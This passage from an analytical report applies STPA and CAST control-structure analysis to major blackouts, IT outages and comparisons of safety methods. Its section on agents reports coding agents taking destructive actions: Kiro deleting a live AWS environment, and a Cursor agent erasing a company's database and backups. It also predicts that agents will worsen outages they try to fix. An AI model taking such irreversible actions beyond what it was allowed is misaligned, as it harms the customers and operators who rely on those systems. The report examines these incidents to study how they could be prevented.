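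No other large cloud operator appears to have published a programme like Google's. Adrian Cockcroft, then at Amazon Web Services, recommended STPA in his talk *Failing over without Falling over* for analysing what can go wrong when a service switches to a backup, but a talk by one employee does not establish that Amazon uses it. Microsoft describes a search for risks on its Azure cloud as resiliency threat modelling, which may or may not involve similar work. Vijayaraghavan, Ramalingam and George (2025), at the consultancy Accenture, have presented on STPA for distributed software, and an outside analysis on the blog Entropic Thoughts uses it to examine an Amazon outage.

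## What do control structures show about major blackouts?

Google used CAST to investigate wrong city names on a map. A blackout is a harder case, because dozens of organisations control a national grid and it can collapse before anyone in a control room reacts. CAST has five parts:

1. Investigators name the loss, the hazard that led to it, and the safety constraints that should have prevented it. They describe the events without blaming anyone and write down the questions that the events raise.
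2. They draw the control structure as it existed at the time.
3. They examine each controller in turn, usually from the equipment upwards. They ask what it was responsible for, what it did, and what it took to be true, until its behaviour makes sense.
4. They look for flaws that affect the whole structure, such as poor coordination, commercial pressure, or controls that weakened over the years.
5. They recommend changes, make somebody responsible for each one, and arrange feedback to show whether it works.

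A CAST is easier than an STPA because it has to explain only the context that occurred, not every context that might. But it is prone to hindsight bias, because the investigators already know which of the many commands and readings mattered.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of continental Spain and Portugal lost power. A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, published its final report on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the collapse as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first of its kind.

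Estimates of the number of people affected by the 2025 Iberian blackout range from more than 50 million in *Anatomy of a Blackout* (Power Magazine) to 55 million in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) and "near 60 million" in *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (UK Energy Research Centre, 2026). The last figure is close to the entire population of Spain and Portugal, including islands that kept their power.

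The timeline below combines the panel's slides, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), with details from Bialek and Power Magazine:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | Voltage, frequency and power oscillate at 0.63 hertz, driven by the converter controls of a renewable plant |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | A slower oscillation follows, in which Iberian generators swing against those of eastern Europe |
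| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts, and voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts disconnect near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts begin to disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are now open |
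| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |

The panel did not use STAMP, so mapping its findings onto a control structure is an outside interpretation. The loss is the interruption of the electricity supply, and the hazard is excessive voltage. European rules set a range of 380 to 420 kilovolts for 400-kilovolt lines, or 0.95 to 1.05 per unit, the same as on the invented feeder. Several controllers were supposed to keep the voltage down, mostly by absorbing reactive power.

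### Why nothing held the voltage down

Most of Spain's renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, meaning that they absorbed reactive power in constant proportion to the real power they produced. They did not respond to voltage at all. When the large plants cut their output by 500 megawatts, they automatically absorbed less reactive power too. Albustami and Taha, in *The Iberian Blackout*, estimate the effect for a power factor of 0.98:

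500 × tan(arccos 0.98) ≈ 500 × 0.203 ≈ 100 megavars

(A megavar is a unit of reactive power.) The plants pushed the voltage up by following their rule correctly. Portugal's larger renewable plants do help control voltage, and Bialek points out that Portugal had no voltage problem until Spain's collapse reached it.

Conventional plants were supposed to adjust to the voltage. Only ten were available to do so, fewer than usual, and few of them were in the south-west, where most of the solar and wind plants were. Some also did less than the rules required. Bialek says these plants delivered under 75% of the absorption the grid operator requested, but according to ENTSO-E, the rule required a plant's reactive power to match its reference value at least 75% of the time. A plant could therefore obey the rule and still miss its reference value at a critical moment. The rule also did not specify how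 quickly a plant had to respond, and breaking it had no economic consequence.

The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, could also connect shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power, but its staff switched them by hand. At 12:32 they had about 58% of the reactor capacity connected, partly because they had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations pulled the voltage down. They had no time to reconnect those reactors. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. In France, about half of the reactors can connect automatically.

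Red Eléctrica (2025) said in its own account that the reactors had worked correctly but could not make up for generators that failed to provide dynamic control. Even so, a fixed device that switches on automatically can help more than one that a person must switch on.

### Relays with different feedback

An overvoltage relay is also a controller. It disconnects a plant or transformer to protect it when the voltage gets too high. In this blackout, each disconnection also reduced the absorption of reactive power, which raised the voltage for the plants still connected. The equipment lost near Granada had been absorbing 165 megavars.

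Spain's rules allowed the 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. An operator could therefore keep the voltage within the Spanish limit and still have little or no margin before generators were allowed to disconnect.

But the first large disconnections happened well below that limit. Albustami and Taha report that the 400-kilovolt grid near Granada was at 417.9 kilovolts just before the transformer tripped, within even the stricter European range. The relays acted before the control room did, and on different feedback. Some relays measured voltage at other points, such as the low-voltage side of a transformer, where it could already be too high. Engineers had also set some relays to trip too early or without delay. The trade site Digital Substation reports that at least ten trips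 did not comply with the requirements.

Red Eléctrica and the local network companies also lacked feedback from most solar units below 1 megawatt, so a drop in rooftop generation looked much like a rise in consumption on their control-room displays. In the minute before the Granada trip, net demand on local networks rose by about 317 megawatts, partly because rooftop panels had switched off automatically.

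### Two constraints in conflict

Red Eléctrica's operators had to stop the oscillations as well as control the voltage. They reconnected ten transmission lines and reduced exports, following a protocol agreed with France. The oscillations died away, but the voltage rose.

It rose because a power line both produces and consumes reactive power. Production depends on the square of the line's voltage, which changes little, and consumption depends on the square of its current. If the current halves, consumption falls to a quarter while production stays nearly the same. Reconnecting lines spread the current across more of them, and reducing exports lowered the total current.

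In STPA's terms, the unsafe control action could read:

- The grid operator reconnects lines and reduces exports when the remaining voltage controls cannot absorb the resulting rise.

The operators' commands became dangerous because other controls were weak. The voltage stayed within its limits immediately after their actions, and the panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The case therefore differs from the fire on the moving train, where opening the doors and keeping them shut are both hazardous.

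The operators may also have had trouble keeping their process model up to date. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from an American electricity research institute, counts more than 100 manual switching actions that morning. One hundred actions over four hours would average one every 2.4 minutes. EPRI notes that software for checking a grid's security typically runs every 5 or 10 minutes, so the grid could have changed several times between checks. Iberdrola and Endesa, two companies that own power stations in Spain, paid for the review, which is a reason for caution about its emphasis on the grid operator.

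Another operator action resembles a command held too long. The operators had set the direct-current link to France to carry constant power, so it kept exporting after Spain had begun to lose generation.

### The wrong kind of emergency control

The last defence was automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when frequency falls. It worked as designed in both countries but could not stop the collapse. Frequency was falling because excessive voltage had caused generators to disconnect. Cutting off customers helped to balance supply and demand, but it also removed loads that absorbed reactive power and reduced the current in the lines, so the voltage rose further.

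The controller had accurate frequency readings but did not take voltage into account. A context table with both variables would have shown that shedding load at low frequency helps when voltage is low but can do harm when voltage is high. According to Bialek, blocking the command alone would not have saved the grid because the cascade was already too far advanced. Preventing the blackout required earlier action to control voltage.

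### Higher levels in Spain

Red Eléctrica had already noticed that renewable plants did not help control voltage. According to UKERC, it was waiting for regulatory approval to change the requirements when the blackout happened. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) reports that the new procedure was fully in place on 17 March 2026, three days before the panel published its findings. The 435-kilovolt limit came from a 1998 Spanish procedure.

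The regulator, CNMC, is now deciding whether companies broke the rules. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that CNMC has calculated its first proposed sanctions. It also reports that three cases involve alleged very serious breaches, including those against Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) says CNMC expects to close about 50 cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last. Red Eléctrica insists it "did not fail", according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026).

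A CAST would not settle that dispute, because a controller can follow every rule even if the rules leave a constraint unenforced. It would also treat CNMC as one of the controllers. The panel had members from both CNMC and Red Eléctrica, though experts from unaffected grid operators led it.

### The North American blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003 about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint task force from the two countries published its report in 2004. Johnson's *Establishing Public Policy as a Primary Cause of Engineering Failure* uses that report to trace the events with diagrams of violations and vulnerabilities. The method is not CAST, but the events fit a control loop easily because the main problem was lost feedback.

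FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, lost the alarms in its control room at 14:14. The server that ran them failed at 14:41. A backup server took over with the alarm software still stalled, and it failed at 14:54. Each time a server failed, the system paged an engineer in the computing department, but nobody there told the control room. The operators took the absence of alarms to mean the grid was healthy. When a neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had briefly tripped, the operators had no alarm to confirm it.

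At 15:05 a transmission line carrying only 44% of its rated load touched an overgrown tree and shut down. Its load moved to other lines, which heated up and sagged. A second line hit a tree at 15:32 and a third at 15:41. FirstEnergy's staff began to understand the problem at about 15:45, partly from customers' calls.

Another controller should have warned them. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) monitored the regional grid's reliability with a state estimator, a program that estimates the grid's condition from measurements. At 12:15 the program's results stopped matching the readings because it had no data about a line that had failed. An operator turned off its automatic runs, corrected the problem, and went to lunch without turning them back on. Colleagues noticed at 14:40, but missing data about another line then delayed a good result until 15:41, the same minute the third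 line hit a tree. Johnson stresses that the program had worked as intended when it reported the mismatch.

The two blackouts call for different remedies. FirstEnergy's operators spent about an hour and a half without alarms, so a message from the computing department could have given them time to reduce the load on the lines. In Spain, only automatic controls could act in the last 38 seconds, so better displays alone would not have been enough then. But protective relays spread the outage in both cases. Many relays in North America disconnected lines that were overloaded but had no fault, and relays in Spain disconnected plants that should have stayed on.

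### Deregulation as a cause

Johnson traces the causes up to public policy. A 1978 law let new companies sell electricity without taking on all the reliability duties of the established utilities, and a 1996 federal order gave energy traders access to the grid. Critics argue that competition reduced the utilities' earnings and left nobody with enough reason to invest in transmission lines. Defenders reply that deregulation had little to do with the blackout and that political interference in the market did more harm. Others blame the particular way the United States opened its grid.

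Johnson sets out these arguments without choosing between them. A control structure cannot settle which is right, but it can show a narrower flaw that exists either way. The North American Electric Reliability Council, which wrote the industry's standards, was a private body that relied on peer pressure. It had no detailed standard for trimming trees and did not require emergency training. Spain's rule on reactive power had a similar weakness, since a company lost nothing by breaking it.

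Learned components appear to play no role in either investigation's account. The causes in ENTSO-E's summary involve people, fixed rules and conventional equipment, as do the events Johnson describes. The blackouts are therefore evidence about control structures in general. They do suggest one difficulty for learned control, because a model trained on European grid data from before April 2025 would have had no example of a blackout caused by overvoltage to learn from.

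### Did the investigators miss anything?

Secondary sources disagree about how many recommendations the Iberian panel made. Power Magazine lists 23, of which 21 are new and two amend recommendations from a 2024 incident in south-east Europe. PV Tech also counts 23 and says that 13 address root causes. Digital Substation gives 21, probably because it leaves out the two amended ones. Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* gives 17.

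The panel already recommends most of the changes that the control-structure analysis suggests. It wants generators to respond to voltage, reactors to switch automatically, and grid operators to check relay settings. It also wants Spain to keep to the European voltage range and emergency plans to cover fast voltage changes. Finally, it recommends realistic grid-restart tests every three years. González (2026) reports in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* that the CNMC warned nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process.

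Three further recommendations follow from the control structure and do not appear as separate items in Power Magazine's list:

- **Check one remedy against the other hazard.** Before operators reconnect lines or cut exports to stop an oscillation, they should confirm that the grid can absorb the rise in voltage. The panel's call for larger and more visible reserves covers part of this.
- **Examine what the operators could know.** The panel recommends joint training for emergencies and restoration. A CAST would also ask whether the operators' tools could predict the combined effect of a hundred switching actions on an ordinary morning.
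- **Set a deadline for safety rules.** The panel urges regulators to monitor and enforce their rules. It could also have asked them to decide on urgent changes within a fixed time, or to require temporary protection while they decide.

These are modest additions, and specialists had reached similar points without STAMP. UKERC noted slow governance and the side effects of the oscillation protocol. EPRI, which worked from the panel's earlier factual report, noted that public reports had not documented the control room's tools. The control structure helps put these observations in one place, but it provides little evidence that the panel missed something only CAST could find. A full CAST might do better because its investigators would interview the operators and regulators.

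The case is even weaker for the 2003 blackout. The obvious recommendation from the control structure is to make the reliability standards enforceable, which the task force also recommended.

### How much is hindsight?

The control-structure analysis of the Iberian blackout looks tidy largely because the panel's experts had already spent ten months establishing which trips, commands and settings mattered. A diagram drawn in 2024, before the blackout, would have contained the same arrows among many others, without showing which ones were important.

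The grid also looked much safer at the time than it does in hindsight. According to Digital Substation, calculations that morning showed that it could withstand the loss of any single element. By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and voltages were below 420 kilovolts. An extract from the final report, *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), shows that the oscillations met none of the criteria on Europe's official incident scale. Even the extreme voltage during the collapse did not count as a voltage violation in Spain, because it stayed above 1.1 per unit for 16 seconds and the scale required more than 30.

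But people could have foreseen this kind of accident, though not the day or the sequence. EPRI reports that Spanish voltages had repeatedly exceeded their limits and that overvoltage protection had often disconnected generators and customers. Enlit reports the panel's finding that generators had previously failed to provide the expected reactive power. Red Eléctrica's request to change the rules shows that the company understood at least part of the danger.

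Albustami and Taha propose a tool that would help with the sequence by calculating the voltage at each relay and predicting which relays would trip after a disturbance. In a simulated grid with 2,000 nodes, the tool identified the event that started an Iberian-style cascade. The result is encouraging, but they had built the simulation to reproduce a mechanism they already knew, so it cannot show that the tool would have identified the danger beforehand.

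WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel's admission that it could not explain some of the early trips because the plants' owners had no fault records. A control structure can show that this feedback was missing, but analysts still can't explain those trips without the records.

Johnson quotes a commentator who compared the 2003 blackout to a Rorschach test because everyone saw in it evidence for what already worried them. An analyst trained in STAMP will likewise find inadequate control. A fairer test of STAMP would give analysts only the rules, diagrams and incident records that existed before a blackout, mixed with those of grids that did not black out, and check whether they could identify the grid that did.

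## What do control structures show about major IT outages?

An expert panel investigated the Iberian blackout, whereas the main account of an IT outage usually comes from the company responsible, sometimes on the same day. These accounts can be very detailed, but the company decides what goes into them. There appears to be no published CAST of the outages at CrowdStrike in 2024 or at Cloudflare and Amazon in 2025, so reading them as control loops is an outside interpretation. Entropic Thoughts' *AWS DynamoDB Outage Analysis* points out that a proper investigation would also need access to the staff.

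Each outage began with a change to a service that was already running. Releasing a configuration file, like releasing a model, is a control action that can be unsafe in all four ways. Withholding a new detection rule leaves customers open to attack. A faulty file can do harm as soon as machines load it, and a good file can arrive too late. The pauses between stages of a release can be too short, so the file reaches everyone before problems appear on the first machines.

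### Cloudflare's feature file

Cloudflare's servers sit between websites and their visitors. A learned model scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot, and customers can use the scores to block bots. The model depends on a configuration file that lists its features, the traits of a request that it uses to make a prediction. Because bots change their tactics quickly, a database query rebuilt this file every five minutes and the company sent it to the whole network (Cloudflare, 2025).

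At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see details of some underlying tables they could already use. The query that built the file searched by table name without specifying a database, so it began returning duplicate features. Cloudflare's traffic software had a limit of 200 features, well above the 60 or so in use. When a file exceeded the limit, the software crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. The number of features must have more than tripled to exceed the limit, although Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size.

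The unsafe control action could read:

- The file generator sends a new feature file to the whole network when the file holds more features than the traffic software can load.

A CAST would ask what each controller took to be true. Cloudflare's account suggests these answers:

| Controller | What it took to be true | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Database engineers | The change would only show users tables they could already use | It would also change the result of a query that another program relied on |
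| File generator | Every row was a different feature | Many rows were duplicates |
| Traffic software | A file made inside the company would be valid | The file was over the limit |
| Incident team | An attack might be under way | The company's own file was causing the crashes |

During this outage, Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software. The newer one crashed on the oversized file. The older one kept working but failed to generate scores properly and gave every request a zero, so customers who blocked bots also turned away many real visitors. Neither failure was a wrong prediction, so the outage would have happened even with a perfectly accurate model, and more accuracy tests would not have prevented it.

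Machine learning contributed less directly. The model had to be updated often, so Cloudflare had built a fast path from one database query to every server it ran.

### Two hours to find the cause

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but the incident team began concentrating on restoring an older feature file only at 13:37. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Diagnosis therefore took about two hours and the repair just under one.

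The feedback was misleading because the network kept recovering. Engineers were introducing the new permissions gradually, so a file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had run the query. If half of the database had the new permissions, each new file would have an even chance of being bad, and the six files produced in half an hour would have a 97% chance of including both good and bad ones. Errors that come and go like this can look like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate equipment, also went down by coincidence, and some of the team took this as a sign that an attacker was targeting both.

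Gradual release is normally a safeguard, but here it made the fault harder to recognise. Checking the feature files as the permissions spread would have helped.

Entropic Thoughts' *Questions for Cloudflare*, an informal analysis based on STPA, argues that the company's first list of remedies contained many new controls but very little new feedback. Staff already had the control action they needed, copying an older file, but did not know they should use it. The outage's timeline supports most of this argument, but the repair itself also took nearly an hour, and Cloudflare (2026) later acknowledged that its own security systems had kept staff from the tools they needed. Customers had a similar problem, because the login page for Cloudflare's control panel depended on a service that the outage had disabled.

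### Cloudflare's redesign

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare had a second outage, which affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Engineers had changed the configuration of a security tool to protect customers from a newly found software flaw, and the change again reached the whole network at once.

Cloudflare already released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of its customers, and automatically returned to the old version if something went wrong. Configuration changes skipped these stages and could reach 90% of its servers within seconds. After the second outage, Cloudflare made staged release of configuration its most important project. Its first list of remedies, published on the day of the November outage, had left this measure out. The questions from Entropic Thoughts had also left it out, which shows that an informal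 control analysis can miss an important constraint.

Cloudflare announced on 1 May 2026 that the work was complete. Most internal configuration changes now spread gradually while software monitors the network's health and reverses any change that causes problems. If a server cannot read a new feature file, it keeps the last one that worked. If it has no such file, it lets traffic through without normal bot detection. The company also created emergency access routes for 18 important services and practised using them with more than 200 staff.

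Cloudflare says that a repeat of the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. This is plausible, but it is the company's own prediction about a fault it already understands. Keeping the old file also creates a new scenario, in which the model runs for days on outdated features because nothing has crashed. One of the questions from Entropic Thoughts was how long this could go on before anyone noticed. Staged release also delays updates. If a file passes through four stages of five minutes each, it reaches the last servers 20 minutes later, by which time the generator has produced four newer files.

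### CrowdStrike's missing input

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is security software that runs in the Windows kernel. It includes learned models, but the update that caused the outage of 19 July 2024 consisted of matching rules that the company's engineers wrote.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs. In February 2024 the company introduced a new type of rule defined as using 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. This did no harm at first, because every rule accepted any value for the 21st input. One of the rules released on 19 July required a comparison with that input, so the sensor tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) describes the update as providing 21 inputs to a sensor that expected 20, but the full analysis shows that the update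 required an input the sensor could not supply.

A program called the Content Validator had approved the new rule. It checked rules against the written definition, so its process model included 21 inputs, while the installed sensors had 20. All 12 automated test cases used a wildcard for the 21st input, as did the four earlier releases, whose success had given the company confidence in the process. The approval, tests and earlier releases therefore gave no evidence of what would happen when a rule used the 21st input.

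CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reveals the same gap between software and configuration as at Cloudflare. New versions of the sensor went first to CrowdStrike's own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither protection applied to rule updates. The missing constraint on release could be:

- A new rule must run on a small group of machines, and those machines must report that they are healthy, before CrowdStrike sends it to any others.

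The missing feedback is a report that a machine is healthy. A crashed machine cannot send a warning, so the release system has to treat the absence of a health report as a reason to stop.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines. If the company had first sent it to one in a thousand of those machines and stopped there, about 8,500 would have crashed. *Consequences of Compliance* (Nolan, 2024) accepts that a gradual release would leave some customers exposed to a new attack for longer. But faults this severe usually show up within minutes, so a short delay would have been enough to catch this one.

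Withdrawing the update did not repair the machines that had already crashed, because they crashed again each time they restarted. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The biggest-ever global outage*, people had to fix each one by hand. Of Thomas's four classes, this belongs with commands that never take effect. An analyst could have found the problem by asking how CrowdStrike would correct a bad update on a machine that could not start. Nolan notes that Akamai, an internet company, solved a similar problem 20 years earlier with "crash rejection". A sensor that refused any file that had just made it crash might have recovered without help.

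Nolan also looks higher up the control structure, at security certification rules. Many organisations install products like Falcon to satisfy these rules, which has created a captive market for a few suppliers. The people who write the rules may make each organisation safer from attackers while making many hospitals and airlines depend on the same software.

### Amazon's Kiro agent

Kiro, the controller in the Amazon outage, was itself a learned component. It is a coding agent, a program that uses a language model and can make changes on a user's behalf. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, let Kiro change a live system. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided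 to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report. AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and the engineers did not need the second person's approval that is normally required.

Amazon rejects this account and blames user error. It says the cause was a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and that any other tool or a manual action could have led to the same problem. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

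A control-structure reading does not need to choose between these accounts. The unsafe control action is the same in both:

- Kiro deletes an environment when customers are using the service that runs in it.

An STPA would include in its scenarios both the newspaper's account of why Kiro gave the command and Amazon's account of why nothing stopped it. Both lead to the constraint that no engineer or agent may delete a live environment without a second person's approval. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

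The disagreement does matter for deciding how much of this work to give to agents, because that depends on how often they choose destructive commands compared with engineers. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but these public statements include no figures. They also don't include what the engineer asked for or what Kiro could find out about the environment. Better feedback would help only if Kiro lacked the information that customers were using the service, and it may have had that information and deleted the environment anyway.

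Investigators using CAST would also examine Amazon's managers, who had set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro and were tracking adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The investigators would ask whether anyone had been checking Kiro's permissions as closely.

Peer review also has limits. *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) applies CAST to a learned model that chose patients for a special care programme. The model predicted future insurance claims as a proxy for medical need, and it gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. Doctors could enrol patients themselves, but they trusted the model and shared some of its bias. A reviewer who trusts an agent's plan may likewise approve the deletion of a live system.

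### Agents and outages in 2026

Smaller companies had worse losses. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* identifies the agent as Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the same command erased the backups and that the outage lasted 30 hours. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes a similar loss the month before, when an assistant deleted a website's infrastructure and backups during a move to a new server.

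Nobody can intervene in nine seconds, so the constraint has to be built into the system. PocketOS's cloud provider could have required separate permission to delete backups, or delayed every deletion and alerted the owner. The alert is essential, as Google's unannounced quota cut showed.

Learned components can also cause outages through the advice they give. After several outages of its online shop in March 2026, Amazon said that in one of them an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The wiki page had once been correct, like the stale voltage reading on the invented feeder. Amazon says that the cause was unrelated to AI and that its systems had allowed one team's error to spread further than it should have.

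In November 2026, a series of outages hit American banks, Microsoft's email service, air traffic and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA). AI models had been finding security flaws much faster, and organisations were hurrying to install the fixes. Forlini (2026) reports in *A failure of implementation* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked faulty fixes to the outages at the NSA and the banks. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). If each fix had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking something, the chance of at least one breakage would rise from 16% with 170 fixes to 75% with 1,400, even if engineers tested each fix as carefully as before.

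Government officials say the outages were not connected, but they could still share a cause higher in the control structure, since separate organisations can face the same pressure without sharing equipment. Delaying repairs is also unsafe, because attackers can use AI to find the same flaws. A security specialist quoted by Forlini compares the repairs to closing a cracked bridge, which is disruptive but better than a collapse.

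Some engineers want agents to respond first when a service breaks and to call a person only if they cannot repair it. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects this to work in many cases, but predicts that an agent will one day cause a harder kind of outage by trying to repair a fault it cannot handle and making it worse. The people who arrive late will have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent has done since. They may also have to counter the agent's repairs as it keeps trying, much as Google Maps staff had to contend with an automatic rollback. Engineers who give an agent this job therefore need a way to suspend it that still works during an outage, and a record of every change it has made.

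## Does STPA find more than other methods, and do analysts agree?

According to the *STPA Primer*, STPA finds all the causes that other techniques find, and more. The two main older methods are fault tree analysis, which works down from an accident to its causes, and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which works up from the failure of each part.

To test this claim, someone has to compare the methods' results item by item and then judge which items matter. Counts alone are not enough. If STPA produces 30 causes and a fault tree produces 20, the 30 might include all of the 20 or none of them.

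### Students and three control systems

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared all three methods at the University of Stuttgart. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner randomly divided 21 students, all of whom had worked with software in embedded systems, into three groups of seven. The students analysed the software that controls train doors, a car's anti-lock brakes, and an aircraft's collision warnings. They used paper templates so that the quality of a software tool would not favour one method.

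Students identified a larger number of distinct software safety requirements with STPA than with the other methods, but they took longer. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had predicted that STPA would be faster as well as more effective. They found no significant difference in how easy the students thought the methods were to use or understand.

This is better evidence than most, because students were randomly assigned to groups and the outcome was measured. But some of STPA's lead may come from the extra time. The outcome measure also favoured STPA, since the students were looking for software requirements, and fault trees and FMEA were originally tools for hardware. Engineers who draw fault trees every week might get more out of them than the students did.

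As with Google's hundreds of scenarios, a higher count of findings does not prove that a method leads to fewer accidents. One requirement that keeps a train's doors shut while it is moving could matter more than ten minor requirements.

### A collision-avoidance system

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), however, compared STPA with FMEA alone and found that the two methods delivered similar results. Their paper, *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, studied a system that warns a driver of a likely crash and brakes the car if the driver does not respond. They carried out an FMEA of this system and compared it with an STPA that Sulaman and others had published in 2014.

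Their FMEA was broader than the traditional kind, which may explain the similarity. It covered software defects, errors at the interfaces between components, and missed timing requirements, as well as broken parts. For example, a defect in the software that determines brake pressure might make the car brake when it should not. The study therefore suggests that a thorough software FMEA can come close to STPA, but it is weaker evidence about an FMEA that covers only hardware. Sulaman also knew the STPA results before the FMEA began, which may have influenced it.

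With FMEA, the analysts also ranked the failures. They scored each one from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and detectability, and multiplied the scores to get a risk number between 1 and 125. STPA has no equivalent step.

The system detects obstacles with radar and cameras, and real cars often use learned models for this. Sulaman and colleagues assumed a simple version of the system and treated object detection as a single component, so they did not test how well either method works on a learned classifier.

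### A blind test at a nuclear plant

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) tried to avoid hindsight with a blind study, in which analysts examined a design without knowing about an accident involving it. Thomas's slides, *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, describe the study as a test of which methods could identify the accident.

The design was for high-pressure coolant injection, in which a steam turbine drives a pump that forces water into a nuclear reactor. A controller sets the turbine's speed by moving a governor valve, which regulates the flow of steam. In slides published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, NRC (2018), Thomas reports that STPA found the problem. The unsafe control action is roughly this:

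- The flow controller opens the governor valve further during an accident when the turbine is already turning too fast.

In the matching scenario, the controller receives its enable signal too early. The slides' diagram suggests that if this happened before any steam arrived, the controller would detect a stationary turbine and open the valve wide, and the turbine could then spin dangerously fast when the steam came.

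This is a good result for STPA, but it covers one flaw in one system. A method that raises many false concerns could also raise the right one, so a fair score would count the false concerns as well as the correct ones.

The study was also less independent than it may appear. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) cites EPRI's 2013 work as research independent of the method's developers. Yet the transcript of a September 2013 meeting, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (NRC, 2013), lists Thomas as a member of the EPRI team that presented the work. Blinding the analysts protects against hindsight, but it doesn't remove the influence of a developer's skill with the method or interest in its success.

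Other comparisons that favour STPA have similar connections to Leveson, who developed the method. She and her colleagues compared STPA with the aviation industry's standard safety assessment, using an aircraft's wheel brakes as the example. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's summary, STPA identified hazards that the standard process had missed, especially ones involving software, people and operations. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner published an STPA-based approach to software safety with Leveson in the same year as their own experiment.

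EPRI's own conclusions were more cautious than the claim in the *Primer*. At the 2013 meeting, its project manager Ray Torok argued that engineers should work from the top down first and then use the results to focus an FMEA, which he guessed might cut a 1,000-page FMEA to 100 pages. Fault trees also work from the top down, so this advantage would not be unique to STPA. EPRI found that no single method in its existing form could deal with all the hazards of digital systems in nuclear plants, and suggested combining two established ones. Sandia National Laboratories then combined STPA with fault trees in a method called HAZCADS. A fault tree can also provide probabilities, which STPA does not, so combining the two does not refute the superset claim.

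### Autonomous and remote mining

Researchers in Queensland, Australia, tried four methods with people from the mining industry. Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, held three one-day workshops in 2021, each with eight or nine industry participants. The workshops covered driverless haul trucks, automated underground coal cutting, and a coal processing plant that people operate remotely. In each one, participants used the methods in the same order:

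1. HAZID, a guided discussion of what could go wrong.
2. FMECA, a version of FMEA that also ranks failures by how critical they are.
3. SAfER (Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience), which asks how people might actually make decisions, for example by following a procedure, copying a colleague or guessing in a panic.
4. STPA.

All four produced similar information. Participants then rated the methods from 1 to 5:

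| Method | Ease of learning | Overall effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
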